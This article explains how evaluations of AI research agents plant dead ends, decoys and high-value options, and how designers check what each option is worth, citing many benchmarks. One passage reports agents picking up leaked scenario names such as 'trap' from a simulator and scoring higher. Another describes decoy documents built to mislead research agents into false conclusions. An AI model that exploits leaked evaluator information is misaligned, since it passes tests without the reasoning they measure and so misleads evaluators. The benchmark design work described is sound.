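# Research tasks with planted dead ends and options of known value

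## What is a planted research environment, and what problem does it solve?

A planted research environment is a test for AI research agents in which the designer lays out the possible directions of work in advance and knows what each is worth. Some directions are dead ends, and one may be worth far more than the rest. The agent is not told these values and must decide where to use a limited number of experiments or hours of computing. The designer can then score that decision separately from the quality of the work that followed it.

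A research agent is a language model with tools that plans and runs experiments over many steps. A simple example is Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, which Yu, Bai and colleagues describe in *PrimeScientist* (2026). In autoresearch, a single agent reads a written plan, edits the file that trains a model, runs a fixed-length training experiment, and keeps or discards the change before the next round. Such an agent can come up with another idea easily, but testing it takes a full cycle of coding, debugging, training and analysis. Agents therefore produce more directions than anyone has the resources to pursue. Prioritization means deciding which directions get time and compute, in what order, and when to stop.

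Yu and colleagues treat prioritization as a sequential decision problem. At each step the agent has a set of plans, a record of past results, and a remaining budget *B* − *U*, where *B* is the total budget and *U* is the amount used. It can draft or revise a plan, carry one out, or stop. The best policy maximizes the expected research value at the moment of stopping. The right choice depends on the remaining budget, since an uncertain direction may be worth trying with forty runs left but not with two. Their system gives more weight to promising plans as the budget runs down. Across 12 AI research tasks, it raised the average reward by 10.3% over autoresearch, with 50.6% fewer attempts and the same allowance of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). The two systems also differ in how they draft plans, so better choices of direction probably explain only part of the gain.

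### Why the final score is not enough

The same difficulty arises whenever a project ends in a single number. The direction matters, but so does the execution, and so does luck. Roughly:

observed gain = true worth of the direction − what poor execution lost + chance

Suppose two agents try to improve an image classifier. The first cleans up mislabelled training data, which is worth 4 percentage points, but a bug in its script also discards good examples and loses 3.5 of those points, so it reports a gain of 0.5. The second swaps one component of the network for another, which is worth nothing on this model. It trains the new network five times from different random starting points and reports the best run. If the runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of five will be about 1.2 points above the true value on average. The second agent's average reported gain is therefore more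 than twice the first's, even though it chose the worse option.

In real evaluations, too, an agent can execute a good direction badly. In one comparison in *InnovatorBench* (2025), a benchmark of language-model research tasks, an agent given the correct solution as a hint did worse than the same model without it, because small errors in its training and inference scripts ruined the result. Luck is harder to detect because many evaluations do not repeat their runs. *rTaste* (2026), in which six models proposed, forecast and ranked small experiments, ran each condition only once and lists this as a limitation.

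Repeating runs averages out luck but not poor execution, so an agent that codes badly will make its good directions look poor every time. Some designers therefore hold one factor fixed. *FML-bench* (2026) gives six research agents the same code editor and experiment runner, so that differences between them come from strategy. *Into the Unknown* (2026) instead fixes the direction, which an original paper's author supplies, and the agent only has to carry it out. Both arrangements make comparisons fairer, but neither shows what an agent would have achieved with the directions it passed over. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) also points out that a gain can come from the evaluator as well as from the search, and a leaderboard cannot separate the two.

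### Four kinds of ground truth

A designer who wants to score a choice of research direction needs an independent standard for which direction was better. Designers have used expert agreement, the later course of the field, recorded experiments and planted option values as that standard.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested whether models can pick out the AI safety research proposals that experienced researchers prefer. A language model wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers scored them, with four assigned to each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of colleagues from the other pair only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose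 to 68% among judgments made after discussion and held with strong confidence. The final benchmark also requires the two proposals' scores to differ by at least two points on a five-point scale, and it limits how often a proposal may appear. That left 92 pairs, on which the estimated agreement is 77%. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 60%, and almost all the others were indistinguishable from chance.

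The 77% applies only to the pairs that survived this filtering, and would be lower for research proposals in general. More importantly, nobody ran the proposed experiments as part of the study. When Baig and colleagues sorted the reasons for disagreement, the largest named group (23%) was different empirical expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalize. A vote cannot settle those questions, though an experiment might. Expert agreement can establish what experienced people would back at the outset, which is useful when results are years away, but it is a weaker guide to what the work will yield. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) compared reviewers' scores for 43 research ideas before and after execution. On a ten-point scale, AI-written ideas lost 1.0 point for novelty, 1.8 for excitement and 1.9 for effectiveness, while the scores of human ideas hardly changed.

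A second standard for judging a research decision is what the field later did. *ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 tasks from four areas of AI research. Each task comes with a library of papers published up to a cutoff date, such as 30 September 2025, and requires a decision about which direction will gain momentum, which bottleneck to attack, how to rank a team's options, or which kind of venue suits a project. The evaluator compares the answer with targets drawn from papers that appeared after the cutoff. Working through the library only slightly improved agents' alignment with later developments. With GPT-5.2 as the underlying model, alignment rose from 0.619 for the bare model to between 0.636 and 0.648 for three agent designs, on a scale from 0 to 1. An estimate of how persuasive reviewers would find the answers rose more, from 0.688 to between 0.741 and 0.748. One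 planning answer from another model scored 0.892 for its use of evidence but 0.200 for alignment, because it ranked last the problem that the reference ranked first.

*ForeSci* can establish whether a judgment based only on what was knowable at the time anticipated where the field went. But fields also follow fashion, funding and hardware, and a direction nobody took leaves no papers behind, even if it was a good one. The tasks also become less useful over time, because newer models may have been trained on the answers. Tian and colleagues could therefore only use models whose knowledge ends before 30 September 2025.

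Recorded outcomes are a closer measure of actual worth. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experiments from nine research settings, which took 171,862 hours on H100 GPUs, or about 65 hours per experiment. Each record pairs a change to a training or inference recipe with the gain it produced over a fixed starting point. A model sees sixteen candidate changes without their results and selects three, and its score depends on how much gain it lost by missing the best one. When the model could read records of other experiments from the same setting, that loss fell by 58.2% on average. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to the points where past agent runs diverged.

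The value of a research idea depends on the project in which it is tried. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a simple statistical method looked at how variants of an optimizer called Muon had done elsewhere and predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But the starting recipe in the new setting already used Muon, and the change made the result worse by 0.036 bits per byte.

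Records cover only experiments that somebody ran. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026), which replays past experiments on recommender systems, has outcomes only for combinations of changes that were already tried, so it can't show an agent how a new idea would turn out. A recorded failure may also be due to faulty code, in which case the answer key could mark a good choice as bad because it was badly executed.

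The remaining option is for the designer to plant the payoffs. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, simulate a campaign of laboratory measurements in which every candidate has a true value known to the designer and every reading is noisy. The agent has a fixed number of measurements and must keep choosing between measuring a new candidate and remeasuring a promising one. Because the designer knows the true values, a lucky reading earns no credit. Two versions use real protein data, which Karim and Keon scrambled so that no model could answer from memory. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), a test of particle-physics analysis, similarly hides its true values and draws new ones for each evaluation, because a model could match a published value from memory without a sound analysis.

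In a planted research environment, the designer sets the payoff of every option, and so knows what the agent would have gained from the options it never tried. The designer can also change one feature and run the whole task again. But real projects may not contain the same kinds of options, in the same proportions and with the same clues, so good choices in a planted environment don't by themselves show that an agent would choose well in real research.

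### What the designer plants

Suppose an agent has twenty training runs to raise a small language model's accuracy on arithmetic problems. A *planted option* is a direction that the designer put into this project and whose payoff the designer knows. The *payoff* is the true gain from carrying out the option competently, measured on an outcome fixed in advance, here the accuracy on a set of unseen problems. This definition excludes the effects of the agent's bugs and of chance, and fixing the outcome in advance prevents anyone from changing the measure after seeing the results.

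A *dead end* is an option whose payoff is zero, negative or out of reach within the budget. A method that needs fifty runs is therefore a dead end in a project limited to twenty, but it might be the best choice in a project with two hundred. A *decoy* is a dead end that the designer has made to look attractive, perhaps with an optimistic note in the project files or one impressive early result. A *high-value lever* is a planted option that is worth much more than the others but isn't labelled as such. In the arithmetic project, it could be fixing a loading error that cuts off the last line of every long training example. The agent would notice this error only if it looked at the data. The *budget* is the limit on runs, compute, tool calls or time. Without a budget, the agent could try every option, and the order in which it tried them would hardly matter.

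### The parts of the environment

Besides the options themselves, the designer has to decide what the agent sees, what it may do, how much of the budget each action uses, what stays hidden and what counts towards the score. *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026), where agents run experiments to work out which variables influence which, keeps these parts separate. A simulator produces the data, the agent decides what to observe or manipulate, and an evaluator checks the agent's final answer and the steps it took against the true causal model. The separation matters because an agent that can open the simulator's settings can read the answer there instead of doing research.

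A smaller environment by Arxidin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Informative Actions*, is simple enough to describe whole. What it plants is the value of single experiments, not of long research directions, but the parts are the same. The agent sees a description of a Transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) with six candidate components, partial results on three or four simulated datasets, several possible explanations for the improvement with a probability for each, and a budget of 4, 6 or 8 units. It may propose one experiment by naming the components to remove and the number of repeat runs, from 2 to 12. That makes 63 × 11 = 693 possible designs. For |*A*| removed components and *n* repeats the cost is

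*C* = 1 + 0.6|*A*| + 0.35*n*

and the agent knows this rule. Removing all six components with nine repeats costs 7.75 and fits the largest budget. Under the smallest, even two repeats leave room for only three components, so the agent has to pick its suspects. The evaluator keeps the value of each design to itself: the amount by which the experiment should reduce uncertainty among the explanations. The score is that value per unit of cost, as a share of the best that any affordable design achieves, and a design over budget earns nothing.

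Arxidin and colleagues found that scores depended heavily on the form of the agent's answer. When they requested only the name of an action, a fixed procedure filled in the missing details, and every model setting scored 13.4%. When they requested the complete design, scores ranged from 53.3% to 76.9%, so the low score was due to the procedure rather than the models. If an environment leaves part of the choice to someone else's execution, its scores again mix the quality of the agent's choice with the quality of that execution, which is the problem the environment was meant to solve.

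As of autumn 2026, no published benchmark appears to plant both dead ends and a high-value option in an open-ended machine-learning project and then score how the agent divided its effort. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature up to May 2026 and groups it by what is evaluated: literature synthesis, ideation, executable workflows, academic writing, peer review or end-to-end research. How an agent divides its effort among options of known value is not one of these six categories, although the review is selective.

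The evidence comes instead from tasks that each plant one part of the design. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026), perhaps the closest match, inserts five decoy paths into real codebases where agents hunt for security flaws. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gives agents a history of fruitless document searches and records whether they change course. *Failing to Explore* (2026) uses toy search problems with several lower peaks and one highest peak, so it has something like a lever but no research project around it. Results from these tasks can't simply be combined, because an agent that abandons a fruitless document search may still overlook a faulty data loader. No published test has given the same agent both problems under one budget.

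## How are dead ends and high-value directions built into a task?

Designers have six ways to put options of known value into a task. They can generate the whole project from a hidden model, inject one cause into otherwise realistic data, remove a known improvement from a working system, add decoys to a real codebase, measure every option beforehand and give the agent the stored results, or start the agent partway along a line of work that has already failed. The methods differ mainly in where the designer's knowledge of the values comes from. The designer of a generated project knows the value of every option, while in a real codebase the designer may know only the value of the one or two options they changed.

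### Generating a project from a hidden model

Here the designer writes the rules first, and a simulator produces the data from them. The agent sees the data and can run experiments, but it doesn't see the rules. The designer can work out the value of any option from the rules, with algebra or by running the simulator many times.

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a world of this kind to test whether agents can tell causes from correlations. The agent designs a drone by choosing how much armour to give each of seven components, such as the engine, the body and the antenna. It usually gets records of past flights, then has 200 drones and at most ten test deployments to learn what helps drones survive. Finally, it submits one design, the simulator flies 1,000 copies, and the share that survive is the score. A structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable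 depends on its causes and on chance, determines what happens to every drone. Chen and colleagues solved the equations for the best possible design, which survives 78% to 85% of flights depending on the scenario.

Six of the 14 scenarios turn on the drone's antenna. In five of them selection bias produces the false lead, and the sixth leaves the bias out for comparison. Storms hit 80% of missions and damage the antenna. A working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone, so a drone is safer once a storm has destroyed its antenna. If a storm does *d* points of damage and the antenna has armour *x*, the antenna keeps

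HP = max(0, 50 − *d* + min(3.5*x*, 0.8*d*))

of its 50 health points, and each remaining point adds 1.5 percentage points to the chance of detection. Take a storm with *d* = 60. It destroys an antenna without armour. With armour of 10 the antenna keeps 25 points, which adds 37.5 percentage points to the chance of detection. The best armour for the antenna is therefore zero.

The agent's evidence suggests the opposite. The agent can inspect damage only on drones that came back, and most of those have broken antennas, which looks like a weakness to repair. Drones with intact antennas were more likely to be shot down, so fewer of them appear in the sample. The flight records also show a correlation between heavier antenna armour and better survival.

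Seven other scenarios rely on confounding, where a hidden common cause makes two things vary together. In one, the zone where a drone flies determines both its altitude and the level of electromagnetic interference. The interference causes drone losses and altitude has no effect, but drones at low altitude are lost more often, so a stronger engine for climbing seems worth trying. Chen and colleagues took the idea from a 19th-century finding that altitude seemed to protect people from cholera, which was actually caused by contaminated water lower down.

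In most of these scenarios the agent can add shielding and fit one of five modules. The signal filter reduces interference by 55%, while the radar boost, thermal shield, power core and stealth coating don't affect it. With 25 points of shielding and an interference level of 0.6, the equations give a failure probability of about 41% with any of those four modules and zero with the filter. The filter is thus a high-value option among four dead ends, and its name doesn't obviously set it apart.

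Measurement error can make a false lead look real even after the agent has thought of the right explanation. Suppose storms both damage antennas and make drones crash. A careful agent would compare only flights in the same weather. But if some weather readings are wrong, each group still mixes stormy and calm flights, and part of the misleading correlation between antenna damage and crashes remains. In the last scenario, Weather Noise, the readings have 20% noise in storms and 5% in clear weather.

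Chen and colleagues tested 30 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 68.0% survival. Submitting the initial design unchanged gave 49.0%, and random armour gave 52.0%. Agents averaged 72.5% survival in versions without selection bias and 63.8% in versions with it, so the biased records account for a good part of the shortfall. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% at its normal reasoning setting and 65.4% at its highest.

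Good designs rarely came with a correct explanation. Between 87% and 92% of sessions scored zero on the criteria for causal reasoning, although the three language models that judged the reports agreed only moderately on those criteria. The designs can also be checked without a judge. In 9.7% of 504 antenna sessions, an agent tried antenna armour of 5 or less, close to the best value, and then submitted a design with 10 or more. In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 did this after getting 70% survival at armour 5.

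Some of this drift may be due to noise. If an agent spreads its 200 drones evenly over ten deployments, each has only 20, and a measured survival rate of 70% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Even a skilled experimenter would find it hard to separate a good design from a very good one. The study's four simple baselines don't include a skilled experimenter with the same 200 drones, so it is unclear how much of the gap to the optimum could be closed by better reasoning.

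The study also showed that a hidden model can easily leak. The simulator's interface at first returned the internal name of the scenario, which could include words such as "trap" or "env_shift". Agents from the 13 affected models repeated the name in 20% to 62% of their final reports. Survival on those trials averaged 18.5 percentage points higher than after Chen and colleagues removed the name. Their main results come from the repaired version.

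### Injecting one cause into realistic data

A designer who wants less artificial data can start from real records and change one thing. Suppose an image classifier is trained on 50,000 photographs from several cameras, and the designer swaps two labels on a third of the pictures from one camera. The agent sees an ordinary-looking dataset and disappointing accuracy. The designer keeps a list of the altered pictures and trains the classifier once on the altered labels and once on the originals. If accuracy is 81% with the altered labels and 87% with the originals, finding and repairing the fault is worth 6 percentage points.

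The rest of the dataset keeps its duplicates, odd exposures and accidental errors, which someone writing a simulator might never think to include. However, nobody knows how much fixing them would help. The designer knows the value of the injected cause but can't claim it is the best option in the project without testing others. The edit may also leave traces unrelated to its effect, such as the same date on every altered file.

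### Removing a known improvement

Another approach starts with a system that already works well. The designer removes one improvement and gives the agent the remaining working code and a score to beat, without revealing what was removed. The designer then sees whether the agent restores the improvement or finds something as good. The improvement's value is the difference in score between the two versions.

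Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, got their improvements from a public competition, the NanoGPT Speedrun. Participants try to train a small language model, GPT-2, to a fixed level of error as quickly as possible on one machine with eight H100 GPUs. Between June 2024 and May 2025 they cut the time from 45 minutes to less than three, in 21 successive records with published code. The benchmark gives an agent the code of one record and measures how much of the next record's speed-up it achieves. Zhao and colleagues left out one step whose gain came only from a software upgrade, which leaves 19 tasks. The score is

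fraction of speed-up recovered = (*t*<sub>old</sub> − *t*<sub>agent</sub>) / (*t*<sub>old</sub> − *t*<sub>next</sub>)

where *t*<sub>old</sub> is the training time of the starting record, *t*<sub>next</sub> that of the following human record, and *t*<sub>agent</sub> that of the agent's version. If people had cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reached 9.5, it would score 25%.

The agent may get no hint, or it may get a description of the missing change as pseudocode, plain text or a short paper. Without a hint it has to decide what to work on, while with pseudocode it mainly has to implement someone else's idea. Without a hint, no agent recovered more than 20% of the speed-up on average. With pseudocode, agents based on o3-mini recovered about 40%, and with all three descriptions the best of them reached 46%. Even agents that were told what to change therefore missed more than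 half of the speed-up, so a low score without hints can't be attributed to a poor choice of direction alone. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it wrote faulty code when it attempted complicated changes.

All four models in the study date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Newer models may do better because they are more capable or because they saw the records during training. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the latter risk, which affects any task built from a published improvement.

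Each task starts from a human record, so a failure on one task doesn't carry over to the next. When o3-mini instead had to build on its own earlier code, it recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, about 20% of the second and none of the third.

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, removed whole methods from the code of five papers given prominent slots at 2025 conferences. They kept the datasets, scoring scripts and older methods, and checked by hand that no hint of the missing method remained. They put each method back once and came close to the published scores. An agent running GPT-5 beat the older methods in only one of 15 runs, but in that run it also beat the removed method. Garikaparthi and colleagues therefore treat the published result as a soft upper limit. The designer knows how much the removed method improves the score, but there may be a better option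 that nobody has measured.

How much choice the agent has depends on what the designer tells it about the missing piece. *LMR-BENCH* (2025) names the function the agent has to write, so the task tests implementation and leaves no direction to choose. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) withholds an established finding about language models, and the agent has to plan experiments that would reveal it. Agents' F1 scores, which combine how many of the known findings they recovered with how many of their claims were right, stayed below 50 out of 100. The experiments are light, and agents failed mostly in planning and drawing conclusions, while coding was a smaller problem. Light experiments thus make it easier for the final score to reflect judgment.

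### Adding decoys to real material

The designer can also add directions that lead nowhere, instead of taking something out. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* adds decoy paths to real codebases for agents that hunt security flaws. The agent sees all the code but doesn't know which parts are new. The designer knows that an addition is worthless because they built the obstacle. For example, a function might look open to attack while an earlier check blocks every dangerous input. In a machine-learning project, the equivalent could be a half-finished module with a note that it gained two points on another dataset.

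This way, the designer knows the dead ends well but knows almost nothing about the other directions. The original code may contain useful directions that nobody has noticed, and an agent that pursues one of them has not necessarily chosen badly. A decoy can also prove useful when an agent combines it with a change the designer didn't foresee.

Decoys can be documents as well as code. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes a system that takes a research question, writes a specific false conclusion, and generates credible-looking documents to support it. The documents name institutions of varying authority as their source. The benchmark then records whether an agent searching for evidence adopts the false conclusion in its report. The models that checked this material consistently classified it as misleading, yet research agents still adopted some of the conclusions, even after limited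 exposure. Models seem to recognize a false claim more easily when asked about it than when they encounter it during a long search.

### Measuring every option beforehand

If the set of options is small enough, the designer can run all of them in advance and store the results in a table. When the agent proposes an experiment, it gets the stored result at once. It sees only the results it has requested.

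Such tables come from neural architecture search, the automated design of network structures. In *NAS-Bench-101*, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) listed every distinct network module with at most seven nodes, nine connections and three types of operation, about 423,000 in all. They trained each one on a standard set of small images, three times at each of four training lengths. This produced over five million trained models and took more than 100 years of computing time on Google's TPU chips.

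A search program requests a module and a training length, and receives one of the three recorded runs at random, so results vary as they would in real training. Each request adds the recorded run's training time to a total, and the search ends when the total reaches a limit. The program sees accuracy on a validation set, but its score is a form of regret measured on separate test images: the gap in average test accuracy between the best module in the table and the one the program chose.

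The best module averages 94.32%, and a random pick has roughly a one in 50,000 chance of being that module or one of the few that are statistically hard to tell from it. But a module modelled on ResNet, a well-known human design, already reaches 93.12%. The table therefore has a very rare best option but not much of a high-value direction, because the best module gains only 1.2 percentage points over a known design. *NAS-Bench-201* (2020) later provided a smaller table of 15,625 modules with results on several datasets.

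The method needs a lot of compute when each experiment is large. The training experiments that Wang and colleagues collected took about 65 GPU-hours each. Ten changes that can each be on or off make 1,024 combinations, and at that rate three runs of every combination would take about 200,000 GPU-hours. Like other records of past experiments, a table also lacks results for anything new that an agent proposes. *InquiTree* (2026) uses a tree of study results prepared from a published paper, and can return a plausible but false result with a probability that the designer sets. A designer can use this to measure how much false evidence it takes to mislead an agent.

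### Starting partway along a failed line of work

The agent can also join a project after someone has spent part of the budget on a direction that doesn't work. It sees the existing code, logs and notes, but not what further work would yield. The designer knows this because they either followed the direction to the end or built the obstacle themselves. In one task from *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), an agent receives the logs of five failed rounds of tuning in which the training curves have levelled off, and it passes if it recommends stopping.

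Prewritten project histories are easy to produce and put every agent in the same position, whereas an agent that starts from scratch might never enter the dead end. However, if every history ends in failure, an agent that always recommends stopping would get a perfect score. The designer therefore needs a matched control, a version that differs only in the feature under study, such as similar logs from a project where a sixth round succeeds. An inherited failure may also be easier to abandon than a direction the agent proposed itself. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* also uses prewritten histories, which describe fruitless searches.

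### Why a dead end fails

Dead ends differ in what it takes to recognize them. Some options, like the four useless modules in *CausalGame*, have no effect, and one fair comparison with enough repeats rules them out.

An option based on the wrong mechanism is harder to dismiss because real data support it. Drones at high altitude do survive more often. Collecting more flight records would only make the agent more confident in the wrong answer. To discover the mistake, the agent has to change the altitude while holding the zone fixed, or measure the interference.

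Other options produce an early gain and then nothing more. Some *CausalGame* scenarios start the agent at a design that no small change can improve, although a better one exists elsewhere. To leave the starting design, the agent has to notice that progress has stopped and try something quite different, which may look worse at first. Many models managed this.

A change can also improve the visible score but not the final one. In Weather Noise, storms make up 70% of the test flights but only 30% of the final ones, and antenna armour helps in storms and hurts in clear weather. By the published equations, a design with a fully armoured engine and antenna armour of 22 has a survival rate of about 78% during testing and 50% at the end. The agent could learn from its test flights that the effect of antenna armour depends on the weather, but not how often storms would occur later, so a designer who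 wants to score judgment has to provide some other clue. This kind of dead end hardly exists in *NAS-Bench-101*, where validation and test accuracy after full training have a correlation of 0.999.

Finally, an option may cost more than the budget allows. The agent can recognize such a dead end before spending anything if it knows the prices, as it does in the environment by Arxidin and colleagues. If it has to estimate them, it may not find out until it has spent the budget.

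### How a weak baseline differs from a decoy

A decoy is an option the agent might choose, while a baseline is the starting point for measuring gains. Designers sometimes weaken the baseline on purpose to leave room for improvement. Repairing it then becomes a planted high-value option, but the weak baseline also makes unrelated changes look better than they are.

Suppose a classifier reaches 60% because its learning rate, the size of each update during training, is far too small. Correcting the rate would bring it to 70%. An agent instead trains a new network at a sensible rate and gets 68%. That is 8 percentage points above the weak baseline, but 2 points below what the old network would have reached with the corrected rate. The new network is a decoy that the designer may never have intended. The designer should therefore measure each option against the repaired baseline as well as the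 weak one.

*AI4AI-Bench* (2026) avoids the problem by not altering the baseline. For tasks that involve training, it runs the repository's own code for the same twelve hours, on the same hardware and with the same evaluator as the agent's version, so a gain comes from the changed code rather than extra resources. The speedrunning tasks also start from genuine baselines, since each was the fastest known version at the time.

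### Control, cost and closeness to real work

| Method | Payoffs the designer knows | Cost | Closeness to real work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate from a hidden model | Every option, from the equations | Low once the simulator works | Low, since the designer invented every cause |
| Inject one cause into real data | The injected cause | Moderate, with repeated runs with and without it | High for the data, unless the edit leaves traces |
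| Remove a known improvement | The removed improvement, though a better one may exist | High, with careful cleaning and full-length runs | High, but the agent may remember the answer |
| Add decoys to a codebase | The decoys | Moderate, since each needs writing and testing | High for the code, lower if the decoys look artificial |
| Measure every option beforehand | Every listed option, within measurement noise | Very high at first, then close to nothing | Real results, but a fixed list of choices |
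| Start partway along a failed line | The inherited direction | Low for a written history, higher for a real one | A common situation, but with someone else's past |

The last column is the least certain. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers build and check test environments, distinguishes correctness, diversity, complexity and fidelity to the real situation. It finds that methods for checking correctness are well established, but that researchers have studied the other three qualities much less. A designer can usually show that an answer key is right, but has few accepted ways to show that a project is realistic.

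A designer can also combine these methods. For example, they could remove an important improvement from a real repository, add two decoys, and start the agent after several failed runs, so that the project contains both a high-value direction and several dead ends. The value of each option would then depend on the others. If the missing improvement is a repair to the data loader, a larger network might help only after that repair. The designer would therefore have to measure the options both individually and in the combinations that an agent is likely to try.

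## How do designers check what each planted option is worth?

Designers check what each planted option is worth by running the project several times with and without it. They also confirm that an agent could reach the high-value option within the budget, give each dead end a fair chance to succeed, and look for good solutions that nobody planned. Without these checks, the answer key contains only the designer's expectations and may reward the wrong choice.

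### Why a planted payoff can be wrong

The designer has to estimate each option's payoff from one particular implementation. A bug in that implementation can make a good option look like a dead end, and a lucky random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices) can make a useless one look good. Hardware matters most when the outcome is speed, since a change that saves time on one processor may save none on another.

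An option's payoff also depends on the rest of the project. Suppose an agent doubles the speed of a GPU kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a graphics chip. If that operation takes 10% of training time, the whole run becomes only 5% shorter. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) therefore compares each kernel's speed-up in isolation with the speed-up it delivers inside the training loop, averaged over three seeds.

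A planted fault may have no effect. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) injected faults into the cloud-computing software OpenStack. Faults written by language models caused an observable failure in 44 of 79 runs, and faults produced by a rule-based tool did so in 21 of 43. In the remaining runs, some faults never activated, and others activated without any visible result. Similarly, a planted fault that cuts off long training examples could have almost no effect if the dataset contains hardly any examples that long, and repairing it would then be worth almost nothing.

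An option's payoff can also depend on the agent. An option may exceed the budget only because the agent keeps making coding errors, and a more capable agent could complete it in time. An agent may also find something better than the lever, which the designer had wrongly assumed was the best option.

### Two audits of improvements with supposedly known value

Benchmarks for code optimization show how often such errors can occur. Each task comes with a reference solution that the benchmark's designers recorded as faster than the original code. The reference works much like a planted lever, because the designers can use it to tell that an improvement exists and roughly how large it is.

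Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, reran the reference patches for all 740 tasks in three benchmarks, GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency. They replayed each patch twelve times, three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine. The machines had the same memory and number of virtual processors but different Intel and AMD chips. A patch passed only if it met its benchmark's validity rule in all twelve replays.

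| Benchmark | Validity rule, simplified | Faster than the original in all replays | Valid in all replays | Median change in running time | Median variation between replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | Each selected test runs at least 1.2 times as fast (1.1 times for some tasks with few tests) | 91 of 102 | 39 of 102 | −54.20% | 3.81 points |
| SWE-Perf | Statistically supported gain of more than 5% | 48 of 140 | 11 of 140 | −0.03% | 1.41 points |
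| SWE-fficiency | Average time saved is more than twice the standard deviation of the new running time | 470 of 498 | 411 of 498 | −56.04% | 2.41 points |

SWE-Perf did worst, even though its measurements varied least, because its improvements were too small. The median change, which for this benchmark counts only the statistically supported part of the gain, was close to zero, so a slight shift in timing could erase it. Chen, Sun and colleagues suggest that this is partly because SWE-Perf measures speed with the projects' existing unit tests, while the other two benchmarks use workloads meant to test performance.

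GSO's improvements were large, and 91 patches were faster every time, but only 39 kept the required speed-up on every selected test. A patch can therefore remain faster across machines even if the size of its speed-up changes. Requiring a patch to pass all twelve replays is also strict, since one with a 95% chance of passing each replay, independently of the others, would pass all twelve only 54% of the time. Many of the 63 GSO patches that failed may still be useful improvements, but a designer couldn't rely on their recorded speed-ups.

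In *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, Le, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,538 smaller tasks from EffiBench, Enamel, EvalPerf and Mercury. Each task has a standard solution and another that the benchmark presents as faster. The original studies had timed each solution between one and six times. Le and colleagues ran both solutions 30 times on a desktop computer with no other programs running. They then used a Mann–Whitney test, which compares two sets of measurements by rank, to decide whether the second solution was faster.

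Only 94 of the supposedly faster solutions, or 6.11%, were significantly faster. The other 93.89% include solutions that failed a test or ran out of time, and a non-significant result doesn't prove that two programs are equally fast. But with 30 runs of each program on a quiet machine, the significance test should detect any difference that is large compared with the noise.

Le and colleagues then inspected 308 of the non-significant cases by hand. In 99 of them the code contained no meaningful performance change, and in 15 of those the two solutions were identical. The other 209 had a better algorithm or data structure, but the test inputs were not demanding enough to show its benefit. For example, one standard solution looks for three numbers that add up to zero by trying every triple, which takes time proportional to *n*³ for a list of *n* numbers. The improved version takes time proportional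 to *n*², but the longest list in the tests has six numbers, so both finish almost immediately. When Le and colleagues had language models write more demanding tests, about a quarter of 1,345 previously non-significant solutions were significantly faster.

Those 209 solutions showed almost no gain on the benchmarks' own tests, even if the idea was good. If a designer plants a sound improvement but evaluates it on data that doesn't show its benefit, the option is a dead end mislabeled as a lever. The designer should therefore measure every option with the same evaluator and type of machine that the agents will use, and make the lever's effect several times larger than the variation between runs. Neither audit covered machine-learning projects scored on accuracy, so failure rates may be quite different for those. A designer who builds a lever from scratch can also give it a larger effect than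 those found in existing code for these benchmarks.

### How many runs a payoff needs

Suppose the accuracy of a training run has a standard deviation *σ*, and the designer makes *n* runs with the option and *n* without it. The standard error of the measured difference is

*σ*√(2/*n*)

With a standard deviation of one percentage point and five runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is 0.63 points and the 95% interval is about ±1.5 points. That is enough to show that an option is worth about 4 points, but not to tell a 1-point option from a dead end. Narrowing the interval to ±0.5 points takes about 31 runs of each version. Checking one large option therefore takes far fewer runs than checking several options whose values differ only slightly.

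Pairing runs can reduce the number needed. *MATERO-RCA* (2026), which simulates industrial faults, gives each faulty run a clean counterpart with the same commands, starting conditions and random draws, so the two differ only in the fault. Using the same seed probably helps less when training neural networks, because one changed update affects every update after it.

Designers need to measure combinations of options as well as single ones, because an option that looks almost worthless alone can add much more alongside another. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) tested every combination of three repairs to a simulated investment agent. The agent, which doesn't contain a language model, has one component that generates scenarios of future returns and another that uses them to choose a portfolio. The paper measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is average return divided by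 volatility. Correcting the expected returns raised the ratio by 0.020 and correcting the scenarios raised it by 0.079, but doing both raised it by 0.221.

Alzahrani used only six seeds, and the 95% interval for the extra gain from combining the repairs includes zero. The number of runs needed to test combinations rises quickly with the number of options. Five options that can each be on or off make 32 combinations, or 160 runs with five seeds each. A designer who checks only the unmodified project, the single options and the pairs needs 16 combinations.

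### Testing the lever and the dead ends

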